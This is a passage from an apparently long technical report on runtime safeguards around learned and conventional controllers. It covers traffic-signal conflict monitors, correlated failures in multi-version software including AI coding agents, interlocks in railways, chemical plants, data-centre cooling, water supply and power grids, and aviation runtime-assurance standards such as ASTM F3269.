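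The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, but rounding by the computer can make the results differ. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders relative to the point being examined. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes on the same parts.

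Critics can fairly point out that most of the programmers had little professional experience and that the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson also limit their conclusion to this one problem. They claim only that a system built this way may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors in a million cases. Programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if they were independent.

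Changing the model or the language didn't reliably change the mistakes. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which is very different for a long, thin triangle.

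Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. They tried every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups had none. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but it had almost no effect on the error that programs shared. The groups that did fail averaged about 415 failures each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group.

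The problem may get worse as AI improves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar errors, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. An agency that used one company's strong model to write its timing program and a rival's to write the safeguard would get less independence than it might expect from using two companies.

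All these experiments compare programs that solve the same problem, though. A signal monitor only compares voltages with a table, which is much easier than choosing good timings, so it has fewer opportunities to repeat the controller's mistakes. Giving the safeguard a simpler job probably makes it more independent than having different people design it. A simpler job doesn't help if both devices start from the same wrong description of the intersection.

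### Conflicting greens on real streets

Hennigan (2011), in *Re: OT: Traffic Light Control*, describes an intersection where most traffic from the east and west turned left, so the two approaches got green lights at different times. At some point somebody replaced the controller, and a standard monitor card, which allowed east and west to be green together, ended up in the cabinet. The timing program was correct, so the intersection ran normally, probably for months.

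Then the controller crashed, and the lights began flashing, as they should. A fairly inexperienced technician restarted the controller, which returned to its factory settings and gave both approaches a green with a left-turn arrow. The card permitted this combination, so the monitor did nothing. The technician heard horns, saw a couple of near misses and put the signal back into flash before any cars collided.

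For this conflict, the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) had been 1 since the card was installed. Its electronics worked, and it had appeared to do its job when the controller crashed and the lights began to flash. Only a test against the intersection's own conflict sheet would have found the error. The controller's factory settings and the standard card both described the most common kind of intersection, so returning to the defaults introduced a danger that the monitor could not detect.

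Manufacturers try to prevent such errors. Advocate (2017), a magazine for lawyers, explains that a monitor typically arrives with a diode on its circuit board for every pair of signals, and the installer removes one for each permitted combination. With a new board, the signal can't run until someone has done this. But this precaution fails if the installer uses a board already configured for another intersection.

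Wiring mistakes beyond the cabinet are harder still for a monitor to catch. Hintersteiner (2004), in *Forensic Engineering Analysis at a Traffic Signal*, investigated an October 1993 crash in Queens, New York, after which drivers on both streets insisted they had had a green light. Eight days before the crash, something had knocked down a signal pole and stripped the insulation off the wires inside. The repair crew wrapped the wires in black tape, which hid the colour coding. About 32 hours before the crash, a crew put the pole back and connected some of the wires the wrong way round, so signals on one street showed the other street's colours.

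Eastbound drivers saw two green lights. Northbound drivers should have seen one green and one red, which would at least have warned them, but the red lamp had burnt out. The maintenance workers said they checked only the signals they had repaired, not the whole intersection.

Hintersteiner doesn't mention a monitor at this signal. A monitor that read the voltages in the cabinet would probably have missed the fault anyway, because the controller was powering the correct wires and the wiring mistake was out in the street. When wires are crossed or the wind has twisted a signal head, the signals drivers see no longer match the voltages the monitor measures. A worker who stands at each approach and watches a full cycle can find either fault in a few minutes.

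Physical damage can also cause conflicting greens. Bonomi (2011), in *Re: OT: Traffic Light Control*, reports two incidents of seeing green lights in both directions. In the first, in the mid-1960s, before conflict monitors were common, an impact had shorted some of the output wires in a roadside control unit. The cause of the second, in the late 1990s, is unknown.

None of these accounts gives a rate, and most are one person's recollection. The same mailing-list discussion offers a little evidence that such events are rare. In an exchange quoted in Ashworth's *Re: OT: Traffic Light Control* (2011), a former ambulance worker recalls many collisions at four-way stops and at dark or flashing signals, and none at signals with conflicting greens. An ambulance crew wouldn't always know what the lights had shown, but the recollection is consistent with flashing signals causing more crashes than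 failed monitors do.

### Better diagnosis, less separation

Newer monitors make errors like the wrong card easier to find, because an agency can read their records remotely through the data link to the timing computer. If the agency can also read the table of permitted pairs, it can compare that table with the approved plan every night, and a wrong table would stay in use for a day instead of months.

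In the formula, better diagnosis reduces the PFD and the extra connections increase *c*. If remote checks reveal half of the dangerous failures almost at once, the PFD in the example falls from 0.0044 to 0.0022. The data link is then worth having as long as it causes fewer than about one in 460 controller failures to disable the monitor too. A simple link that only sends information out of the monitor could easily meet this condition, but one that also accepts commands needs more careful analysis.

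The links have become fairly elaborate. The 2022 cabinet draft from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA takes about 7 pages to define what the monitor checks and about 28 to define the messages it exchanges with the timing computer. Every message the monitor accepts requires more code that has to handle bad input correctly, including input from a computer that has already failed.

Monitors are also being given more to check. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, part of a reference design for road systems, adds a check on the signal colours broadcast by radio to cars. If the broadcast disagrees with the lamps, the process issues requests to flash the lights and stop the broadcast. This is sensible, since a car that acts on a false green is as dangerous as a driver who does. But the check brings data from another networked device into the conflict-monitoring process, and false data could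 cause nuisance trips.

Upgradeable firmware lets a manufacturer fix a bug in thousands of monitors without replacing them, which is a considerable advantage over a fixed circuit, but an update can also install a new bug in all of them. A faulty update could disable part of the protection across a city, whereas a wrong card does so at one intersection. Yearly tests spread over twelve months would take a while to reveal the pattern. Monitors with network connections and replaceable software can also have security weaknesses, so agencies have to protect them against tampering as well as breakdown.

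An agency can limit the damage by updating a few monitors at a time and repeating the full conflict test on each before continuing. It also makes sense not to update the timing computers in the same week, because the agency needs to be sure of the monitor while the controller is new and likely to make mistakes.

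## Where else in infrastructure does the pattern work?

An interlock needs a clearly specified danger, a way to measure it, a safe state, time to act and independence from the controller. Other infrastructure meets these five requirements less evenly than a traffic signal does, and the safe state varies most. A stopped train is nearly always safe. A chemical plant that shuts down is safe but loses money, and a power line that switches off shifts its load to other lines.

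### Railways

Railways had interlocks before they had electric signals. In nineteenth-century signal boxes, sliding metal bars between the levers stopped a signaller from clearing two conflicting signals. Later installations do the same job with relays or computers.

Many railway signalling systems detect trains with a track circuit. A small current runs through the rails of one section and holds a relay closed. When a train enters, its axles connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay, and the relay opens and turns the signal red. A cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect, so most failures stop trains.

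The relays also need checking, because a contact can weld shut. *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), a report from the international railway union UIC, lists a drop test for one class of relay among its essential measures. It also lists a mandatory sequence, "release only after locking", which means the interlocking must lock the movable track in position before it lets a train proceed. This prevents a conflict, whereas a traffic signal's monitor can only end one that has already started.

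Train protection is a separate interlock that brakes a train if the driver passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. A train travelling at 160 km/h needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop if it brakes at 0.7 m/s², so the interlock has to act early. It continually compares the train's speed with a braking curve, much as simplex logic does for a car approaching an obstacle.

A learned controller behind these interlocks could, for example, choose the order in which trains cross a junction. A bad choice would delay passengers but wouldn't put two trains on the same track. Stopping a train isn't always safe, though. A burning train in a tunnel may need to reach the next station, and passengers on a stranded train sometimes climb down onto the line.

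### Process plants

Refineries and chemical plants commonly have one system that runs the process and another that shuts it down. The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, it closes the feed valve regardless of what the main system has commanded. The plant is then safe, but a restart can take days, and start-up is one of the riskier periods in a plant's operation. Operators therefore care a great deal about nuisance trips, which are shutdowns triggered when there is no real hazard.

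The longest-running learned controller in such a plant is probably the one at ENEOS Materials' site in Yokkaichi, Japan. It runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Before 2022, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company replaced those adjustments. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained a policy in it and trained it further when they couldn't explain its behaviour. Operators then reviewed the policy's recommendations for six months and entered the accepted ones by hand.

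The policy took direct control for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the algorithm, reports that the policy then ran for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year, and the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The policy cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

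ENEOS kept the existing alarms and interlocks active, put rule-based limits on the policy's commands and let operators switch it off at any time. The company's production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". That caution is justified because, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, four years without a failure is consistent with a true rate as high as one failure every 16 months. That rate would be tolerable only with a working shutdown system behind the policy.

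A larger application began in 2025 at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), several learned agents jointly control the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Early results show 10% to 15% lower use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% lower use of electricity.

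Process plants suit the pattern because they already have an interlock, and the learned controller doesn't need access to it. The slow pace at Yokkaichi also helps, since a person who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes has time to notice a strange command. But the shutdown system only guards against dangers such as overpressure, so it doesn't check whether the butadiene is pure enough to sell.

### Data-centre cooling

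Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre can't safely switch off its cooling. If the fans stopped in a room of 3,000 cubic metres, servers drawing 550 kilowatts would warm the air by about 9°C a minute, ignoring the heat that walls and equipment absorb. In the safe state, a conventional controller keeps the cooling running, which makes this a simplex design. If that controller also fails, servers normally shut themselves down before the heat damages them, and their users lose the service.

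Google and its AI company DeepMind made data center cooling the best-known case of learned control in infrastructure. In 2016 they introduced a system that recommended settings to operators, and Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later questioned whether the result could be reproduced.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions that had uncertain predicted effects or broke the operators' constraints, then sent the best remaining one to the data centre. The local control system checked that action against a separate set of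 constraints. If the AI broke a safety constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time.

The saving grew from 12% at launch in 2017 to about 30% after nine months. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted a smaller saving as a result.

Later results were more modest. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to a university campus and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller alternated daily with a conventional one from the building-systems company Trane. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near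 its maximum and there was little left to optimise.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because they may have used a predictive controller instead. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at DeepMind, say their core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. The distinction doesn't matter for an interlock, because the controller's behaviour comes from training either way.

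Luo and colleagues also show how hard it is to specify the danger, even in a cooling plant. Their controller had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The building managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some combinations of their rules left the controller with no permitted action, and other rules were so strict that Trane's controller broke them as well.

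The software could guarantee that actions stayed within their limits by discarding any that didn't. It could only predict whether an action would later lead to a bad sensor reading, and the sensors drifted. At one site, a chiller's thermometer gave a different reading from one on the pipe it fed until someone recalibrated the chiller's. The building's own management system checked every command and could change it before it reached the equipment. This check mattered because the neural networks retrained every day, so no advance test could have covered the version in use.

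In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the best recent trial in a working data centre. They trained a policy only on past operating data and ran it in two server rooms in China for over 2,000 hours during 2024. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all of them. Cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14% to 21%, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded its temperature limit. On a small test rig with a stricter limit, two other learned methods saved energy but let the air exceed that limit.

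The percentages correspond to small amounts of power. In a room where the servers drew about 550 kilowatts, the units used about 20 kilowatts instead of 25. A nuisance trip back to the old controller would therefore waste about 5 kilowatts, which costs 75 cents an hour at 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Because a trip costs so little, the designer can set the safeguard to act at the slightest sign of a problem.

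Cooling is thus one of the best places for a learned controller, but data centres still make limited use of them. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments hasn't kept pace with the algorithms. Learned controllers have also spread to cooling in other buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system for the telecom company TELUS, at sites where cooling uses about 40% of the energy.

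### Water supply

A water utility can protect many of its machines with simple devices. A float switch stops the pump when a tank is full, and a pressure switch stops a pump that would otherwise run dry. Neither switch depends on why the controller made its request.

Chemical dosing needs protection against both excess pumping and low water flow. Suppose a water plant treats 250 cubic metres an hour and adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, or 250 grams an hour. If the dosing pump can deliver no more than 500 grams an hour, a faulty controller can at most double the dose at that flow. But if the flow drops to 25 cubic metres an hour while the pump runs at full speed, the dose rises to 20 milligrams per litre. The utility therefore also needs an interlock that stops dosing when the flow is low.

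Contamination is harder to catch. The standard laboratory test for bacteria takes about a day, and by then people have drunk the water. An online sensor can measure the remaining chlorine within minutes, but the chlorine level is only an indirect sign of contamination.

The safe state, with the pumps stopped, is also temporary. If a town uses 250 cubic metres an hour, a full 2,000-cubic-metre tank lasts eight hours. Then the taps run dry, firefighters lose their supply, and falling pressure can draw dirty water into leaking pipes. A learned controller could reasonably schedule the pumps to run when electricity is cheap, provided the utility can restart them by hand well before the tank is empty.

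### Power grids

A protection relay monitors a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree. The relay is an excellent interlock for the line itself because it measures current and voltage, acts within a fraction of a second, and leaves the line unable to start a fire or melt its wires.

An open breaker isn't a safe state for the grid. When a relay trips a line to protect it, the electricity shifts to other lines and makes them more likely to trip. Suppose four identical lines each carry 80% of their rated load. If one trips, the other three carry 107% each. If the overload trips a second line, the remaining two carry 160% each, and if one of those trips, the last carries 320%.

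On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and some areas had none for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The trouble began in Ohio, where several lines failed after touching untrimmed trees. Their load moved to other lines, including a major one called Sammis-Star. At 16:05:57 a relay tripped Sammis-Star, although the line had no fault.

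The relay was performing a backup function called zone 3, which detects faults beyond the relay's own line in case the nearer equipment fails to clear them. The relay checks for a fault by dividing voltage by current. The result is low during a short circuit because the voltage falls and the current rises sharply, but a heavy overload can have a similar effect. If the current doubles and the voltage falls to 80% of normal, the result drops to 40% of its usual value, and the relay may be unable to distinguish the overload from a distant fault.

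A zone 3 relay normally waits one or two seconds so that closer equipment can act first. That is long enough for a short circuit to clear but far too short for a person to relieve an overload. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way. Some relays in Michigan were set to cover more than twice the length of their line with no deliberate delay. From 16:10:36, thousands of events spread across the grid in less than three minutes.

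The Task Force found that all of these relays "operated according to their settings", but also called them the "common mode of failure" that sped up the blackout's geographic spread. It was certain that the relays greatly enlarged the blackout, though they didn't cause it, since Ohio was already in trouble.

Without those trips, the lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before they sagged into something. One smaller line lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. The Task Force thought that an extra 15 minutes to an hour might have let operators recognise the problem and cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. It couldn't give the exact delay, because wind, line length and ground clearance all affect how fast a hot line sags.

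Continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, though not because of overload. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors that made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect in a cascade. Disconnecting protects a generator from high voltage, but it raises the grid's voltage further, because the lines the generator fed then carry less power and the generator may also have been holding the voltage down. According to Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Some small solar installations also disconnected. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that such equipment can react to high local voltage even when transmission voltage is within limits.

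A learned controller didn't cause the problem in Ohio and wouldn't have removed it. A controller that directs power flows could also create the conditions for a cascade without tripping a relay. In the four-line example, the grid survives the loss of one line when each is loaded to 70%, because the other three rise only to 93%. If a learned controller raises each line's load to 80% to save money, every line is still within its rating, but the grid can no longer survive the loss of one. Grid operators guard against this by planning for the loss of any single major component. Software can apply that rule to a learned controller's proposals, but it needs a model of the whole network, which a relay on one line doesn't have.

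### The sectors compared

| Sector | Danger guarded against | Quantity measured | Safe state | Cost of a trip | Learned control in use, or a likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Collision or derailment | Track occupancy, track position, speed | Trains stopped | Delay | Likely role: ordering trains at junctions |
| Process plant | Explosion or toxic release | Pressure, temperature, level | Process shut down | Lost production and a risky restart | Distillation at Yokkaichi since 2022; gas treatment at Fadhili since 2025 |
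| Data-centre cooling | Overheated servers | Air and water temperature | Conventional cooling control | A little extra electricity | Google from 2017; trial in China in 2024 |
| Water supply | Overflow, dry pumps, wrong chemical dose | Level, pressure, flow, chlorine | Pumps or dosing stopped, for a few hours | Falling reserves, then loss of supply | Likely role: scheduling pumps |
| Power grid | Damage from faults and overloads | Current, voltage, frequency | Line or generator disconnected | More load on the rest of the grid, possibly a blackout | Likely role: directing power flows and batteries |

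### Slow damage within the limits

An interlock usually compares a measurement with a limit at one moment, so it misses harm that builds up below the limit. For instance, the insulation in a large transformer ages roughly twice as fast for every 6°C rise in temperature. If a controller keeps a transformer 12°C above its design temperature but below its trip point, the insulation ages about four times as fast, and a transformer built to last 40 years would last about 10.

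The controller has no reason to avoid this damage if its reward covers only energy or money. Longer training doesn't help much, because the damage appears years after the decisions that caused it. Luo and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Their chillers had to share the running time evenly over several weeks, while most other effects showed up within minutes or hours. They did not let the learned controller choose the order in which the chillers ran.

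Another solution is for the interlock to limit how much the transformer ages each year. A meter can add up the ageing and lower the permitted temperature when the year's allowance runs low. At 12°C above the design temperature, 500 hours of operation use up 2,000 hours of life, or almost a quarter of a year's allowance. A small independent device can do this calculation, but it needs memory that survives power cuts, and someone has to reset it correctly after replacing the transformer.

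### Permitted moves that add up

Harm can also come from many devices that each stay within their limits. Data centres are now a recurring example on the grid. They protect their servers by switching to batteries and generators when the supply voltage dips. For the owner, this is an almost perfect interlock, because a false trip does them very little harm.

In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts of load at once. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in its *Incident Review* that the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. On 22 July 2026, a similar fault in Northern Virginia removed about 3,000 megawatts of load, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*.

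Nearby data centres can disconnect from the grid together partly because of a protection rule that Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls "3 strikes you're out". The equipment tolerates a couple of voltage dips and then moves the load to backup power. A single line fault can produce several dips, because breakers often reconnect a line automatically to check whether the fault has cleared. Every data centre nearby counts the same dips. Power Magazine argues that no individual setting was wrong, and that the sites tripped together because the industry had copied its designs from campus to campus.

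Learned controllers could act together in the same way. If 1,000 sites run the same policy, each with a 1-megawatt battery, a single price change could lead them to move 1,000 megawatts within a second, even though every battery stays within its own limits. Controllers with different goals can also interfere with each other. Belter and Głąbowski describe this in telecom networks, where existing rules may undo a change only after service has got worse.

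A rate limit is the cheapest remedy. If each battery can change its output by no more than 10% of its rating per minute, the 1,000 sites need ten minutes to move the full 1,000 megawatts, which gives power stations time to adjust. A small local device can enforce the limit without communicating with other sites. But a battery that reacts within a second can also prevent a blackout after a power station fails, so the designer should apply the limit to commands based on price and not to the automatic response to frequency.

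Random delays can similarly spread out switching. If data centres that have moved 3,000 megawatts to backup power return at random times over half an hour, the grid has to pick up only about 100 megawatts a minute. Their disconnection is harder to spread out because servers need continuous power. Batteries could carry the servers through a short voltage dip and then return them to the grid, and the generators would start only if the voltage stayed low.

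Data centres may disconnect from the grid even when its equipment has cleared a fault correctly, so the grid operator PJM is considering requiring them to stay connected through such faults, which engineers call ride-through. The US energy regulator has also ordered NERC to write reliability standards for such loads. Ride-through shifts some risk back to data centre owners, who would rather disconnect too often than lose a server.

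### When stopping is the harm

A local interlock works as designed when it shuts equipment down, even if that cuts off a service people depend on. In the 2003 blackout, every line that tripped early was protected from damage, but the relays did not measure how many hospitals or water pumps had lost power.

Wide-area protection addresses part of this problem by combining measurements from many places. It can detect that a line is overloaded because others have disconnected, and respond by adjusting power station output or disconnecting selected customers. It can also split the grid into parts that can each balance their own supply and demand. Such a scheme depends on communication links and a model of the network, so it can fail in more ways than a relay, and a false trip can affect a whole region. It should therefore supplement the local relays, which still have to clear short circuits on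 their own.

Some of the benefit is available without a regional computer. The Task Force's modelling indicates that if devices in northeast Ohio had automatically cut off some customers when the voltage fell, they might have acted at or before 16:09:06 and reduced or even eliminated the overloads that spread the cascade. Cleveland did have devices that disconnected customers when the frequency fell. They cut off about 1,750 megawatts after 16:10:39, but by then this was too little to restore the balance between supply and demand. Engineers had known about such tools for years, but NERC's analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that the industry hadn't applied available protection technology consistently enough to slow or stop a cascade.

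Removing an interlock can also help. Many regions of North America stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts or more. This avoids false trips during an overload, but the region then needs another backup to clear a real fault if a breaker sticks.

Staged fallbacks can give operators more time to respond in services with some storage. But a learned pump scheduler might let a water tank that holds eight hours' supply fall to 20% every evening, then refill it with cheap electricity at night. A low-level alarm set at 10% would not sound during this cycle, yet a pump failure in the evening would leave the town with only about an hour and a half of water.

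The utility could instead overrule the scheduler in steps. At 50% a simple local controller starts the pumps whatever the price, at 35% the utility calls out a technician, and at 20% it reduces the supply to large industrial users. The town then normally has at least four hours in reserve but pays somewhat more for electricity. Each step adds a threshold that someone has to choose and test. The last steps may go unused for years, so the utility has to rehearse them.

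## How does aviation certify a learned function behind a monitor?

Since 2017, aviation has had a published standard for putting a safeguard around a controller that nobody can fully verify. Engineers and regulators still disagree about how far the safeguard can replace evidence about the controller itself.

### Levels of rigour

Certification starts from the worst effect an error in a function could have. The more severe the effect, the more rigorously the manufacturer has to develop the function. The last column shows how many objectives the software must meet under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

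| Level | Worst effect of an error | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Aviation relies on rigour because nobody can measure failure rates as low as it requires. Hobbs and colleagues put the limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation at one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

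*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that the certification objectives don't suit learned functions because they assume code written to meet requirements. One standard check measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, which can expose code that no requirement calls for. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing, as the paper notes.

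ARP4754A, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows a manufacturer to develop a part to a lower level if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both go wrong. One part can be developed to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. An autopilot that could fly the aircraft into the ground might need only level C if a separate level A monitor would catch the error. But level C still has 62 of the 71 software objectives, and many of them are hard to meet with a neural network.

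Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found that the aviation literature contains relatively little guidance for engineers on how architecture affects safety requirements or the ease of assurance.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, goes further than the two-part rule by allowing an aircraft to use a function that has been through no accepted assurance process. The standard calls this a complex function. It could be a neural network, or a car component whose maker won't release the source code. The standard is mainly for drones, though it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft.

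Four assured components surround the complex function. The arrangement is a simplex architecture with an added check on incoming data.

| Component | What the designer has to ensure |
|---|---|
| Input manager | It checks the range of all unassured data and the consistency of all data, and reports how accurate and how delayed the data are |
| Safety monitor | It detects behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state, and selects exactly one source of commands at a time |
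| Switch | It obeys only the monitor, and passes on commands from exactly one source |
| Recovery function | It uses only checked data, has a command ready when selected, and keeps the aircraft within its bounds |

The designer also has to add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and make sure the system detects failures in the four components themselves.

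In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the current edition of the standard, which they helped write. The safeguard needs the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If an error in the function could be catastrophic, all four components around it must reach level A.

The standard also limits where the aircraft may use the complex function. If *D*<sub>M</sub> is the set of conditions in which some monitor works and *D*<sub>R</sub> is the set in which some recovery function works, the permitted set is their overlap:

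*D* = *D*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>R</sub>.

Suppose a learned autopilot flies a drone at up to 120 metres. Its monitor relies on satellite positioning, which buildings block below 20 metres. The drone has two recovery functions: a parachute that works above 40 metres, and an automatic landing that works below 60 metres in light wind. In light wind, at least one recovery function works at every height, so the learned autopilot may fly between 20 and 120 metres. In strong wind, only the parachute is available, so the lower limit rises to 40 metres. A conventional autopilot would have to handle every take-off and landing.

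F3269 requires much less of the complex function. None of its 32 numbered requirements covers how to develop or test that function. Its list of best practices includes testing the function appropriately, keeping false alarms at an acceptable rate, and not using the safeguard to make up for poor design, but a designer can ignore these recommendations and still comply.

F3269 also does not require separate hardware. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so the manufacturer has to look for common-cause failures in the wider safety assessment.

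### Who accepts the standard?

The 2021 edition, F3269-21, replaced the original from 2017. ASTM lists it as active in its online store and still includes it in its annual book of standards.

No major authority appears to have formally accepted ASTM F3269 as a general means of compliance. In August 2022, the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, announced in the Federal Register that it accepted another ASTM standard, F3586-22, for the equipment that broadcasts a drone's identity, but it doesn't seem to have published an equivalent notice for F3269. One of the people who wrote about the F3269 revision with Nagarajan works at the FAA, but an employee's participation doesn't commit the agency.

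The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists the standards it recognises for verifying drone designs in *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS*, and F3269 isn't among them. A manufacturer can still propose F3269 for a particular project, but has to persuade the authority each time.

EASA accepts a simpler interlock for one purpose, keeping a drone out of neighbouring areas. The drone has a volume of airspace to fly in, surrounded by a buffer on the ground. Under EASA's *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511* (2021), the chance of leaving the volume must be acceptably low, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, and any software or electronics whose errors could directly take it there must meet an accepted development standard.

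A flight termination system can satisfy the rule by ending the flight before the drone crosses the buffer. An autopilot error then can't carry the drone into the adjacent area unless the termination system also fails. In response to comments, EASA removed the word "independent" from its description of the system but kept the segregation requirements. An applicant who can't meet those requirements may show in another way that no single failure breaks containment.

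This is the closest aviation comes to a traffic signal's monitor. The danger is defined as crossing a line on a map, and the device needs no model of the autopilot to detect it. The rule covers only what happens outside the line, so a drone that comes down inside the buffer has complied. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study that used the same idea for low-flying cargo drones. If the drone crosses its geofence, the safeguard ends the flight before it can pass over a populated area.

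### NASA's proof of the switching rule

If a standard requires a monitor to take over in time, someone has to prove that a particular monitor does. In 2024, Slagel and colleagues at NASA used PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove a general rule for simplex designs. The rule does not depend on how the untrusted controller works internally.

To use it, a designer must prove that a particular aircraft starts in a safe state, stays safe and recoverable between checks, and remains safe for as long as the backup flies it.

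The NASA team applied the rule to three drone examples: following another drone at a safe distance, avoiding an oncoming one, and staying inside a region of airspace. In the second, two drones fly straight at each other, perhaps between rows of buildings, and the backup moves one of them sideways. The drones must stay at least *D* metres apart, either along the route or across it. If each flies at up to *V* metres a second, the backup accelerates sideways at *A*, and the monitor checks every *τ* seconds, the backup must take over when the gap falls to

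*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

The square root is the time the sideways move takes. With a separation of 18 metres, a top speed of 15 m/s for each drone and a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the move takes 3 seconds, during which the drones close by 90 metres. Checking every half second adds another 15 metres. Including the 18-metre separation, the backup takes over at 123 metres.

In the third example, an untrusted controller flies a fixed-wing drone inside a circle. If the drone leaves, the backup turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The ring of spare airspace around the circle must be as wide as the distance the drone covers between checks plus twice its turning radius. At 20 m/s, with a check every half second and a turning radius of 50 metres, the ring must be 110 metres wide.

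These proofs cover any controller, but only under certain physical assumptions. All three assume a maximum speed, so the aircraft must be unable to exceed it whatever the controller commands. The second also assumes that the oncoming drone holds its course, so the proof doesn't apply if that drone swerves to the same side as the aircraft. Slagel and colleagues don't address the difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system, so their result supports a design's logic but provides little evidence about its sensors or electronics.

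### A safeguard around a human pilot

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which rescued an unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, has the best-known operating record of any runtime assurance system. ASTM uses this kind of system as its first worked example. After an automatic recovery, the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

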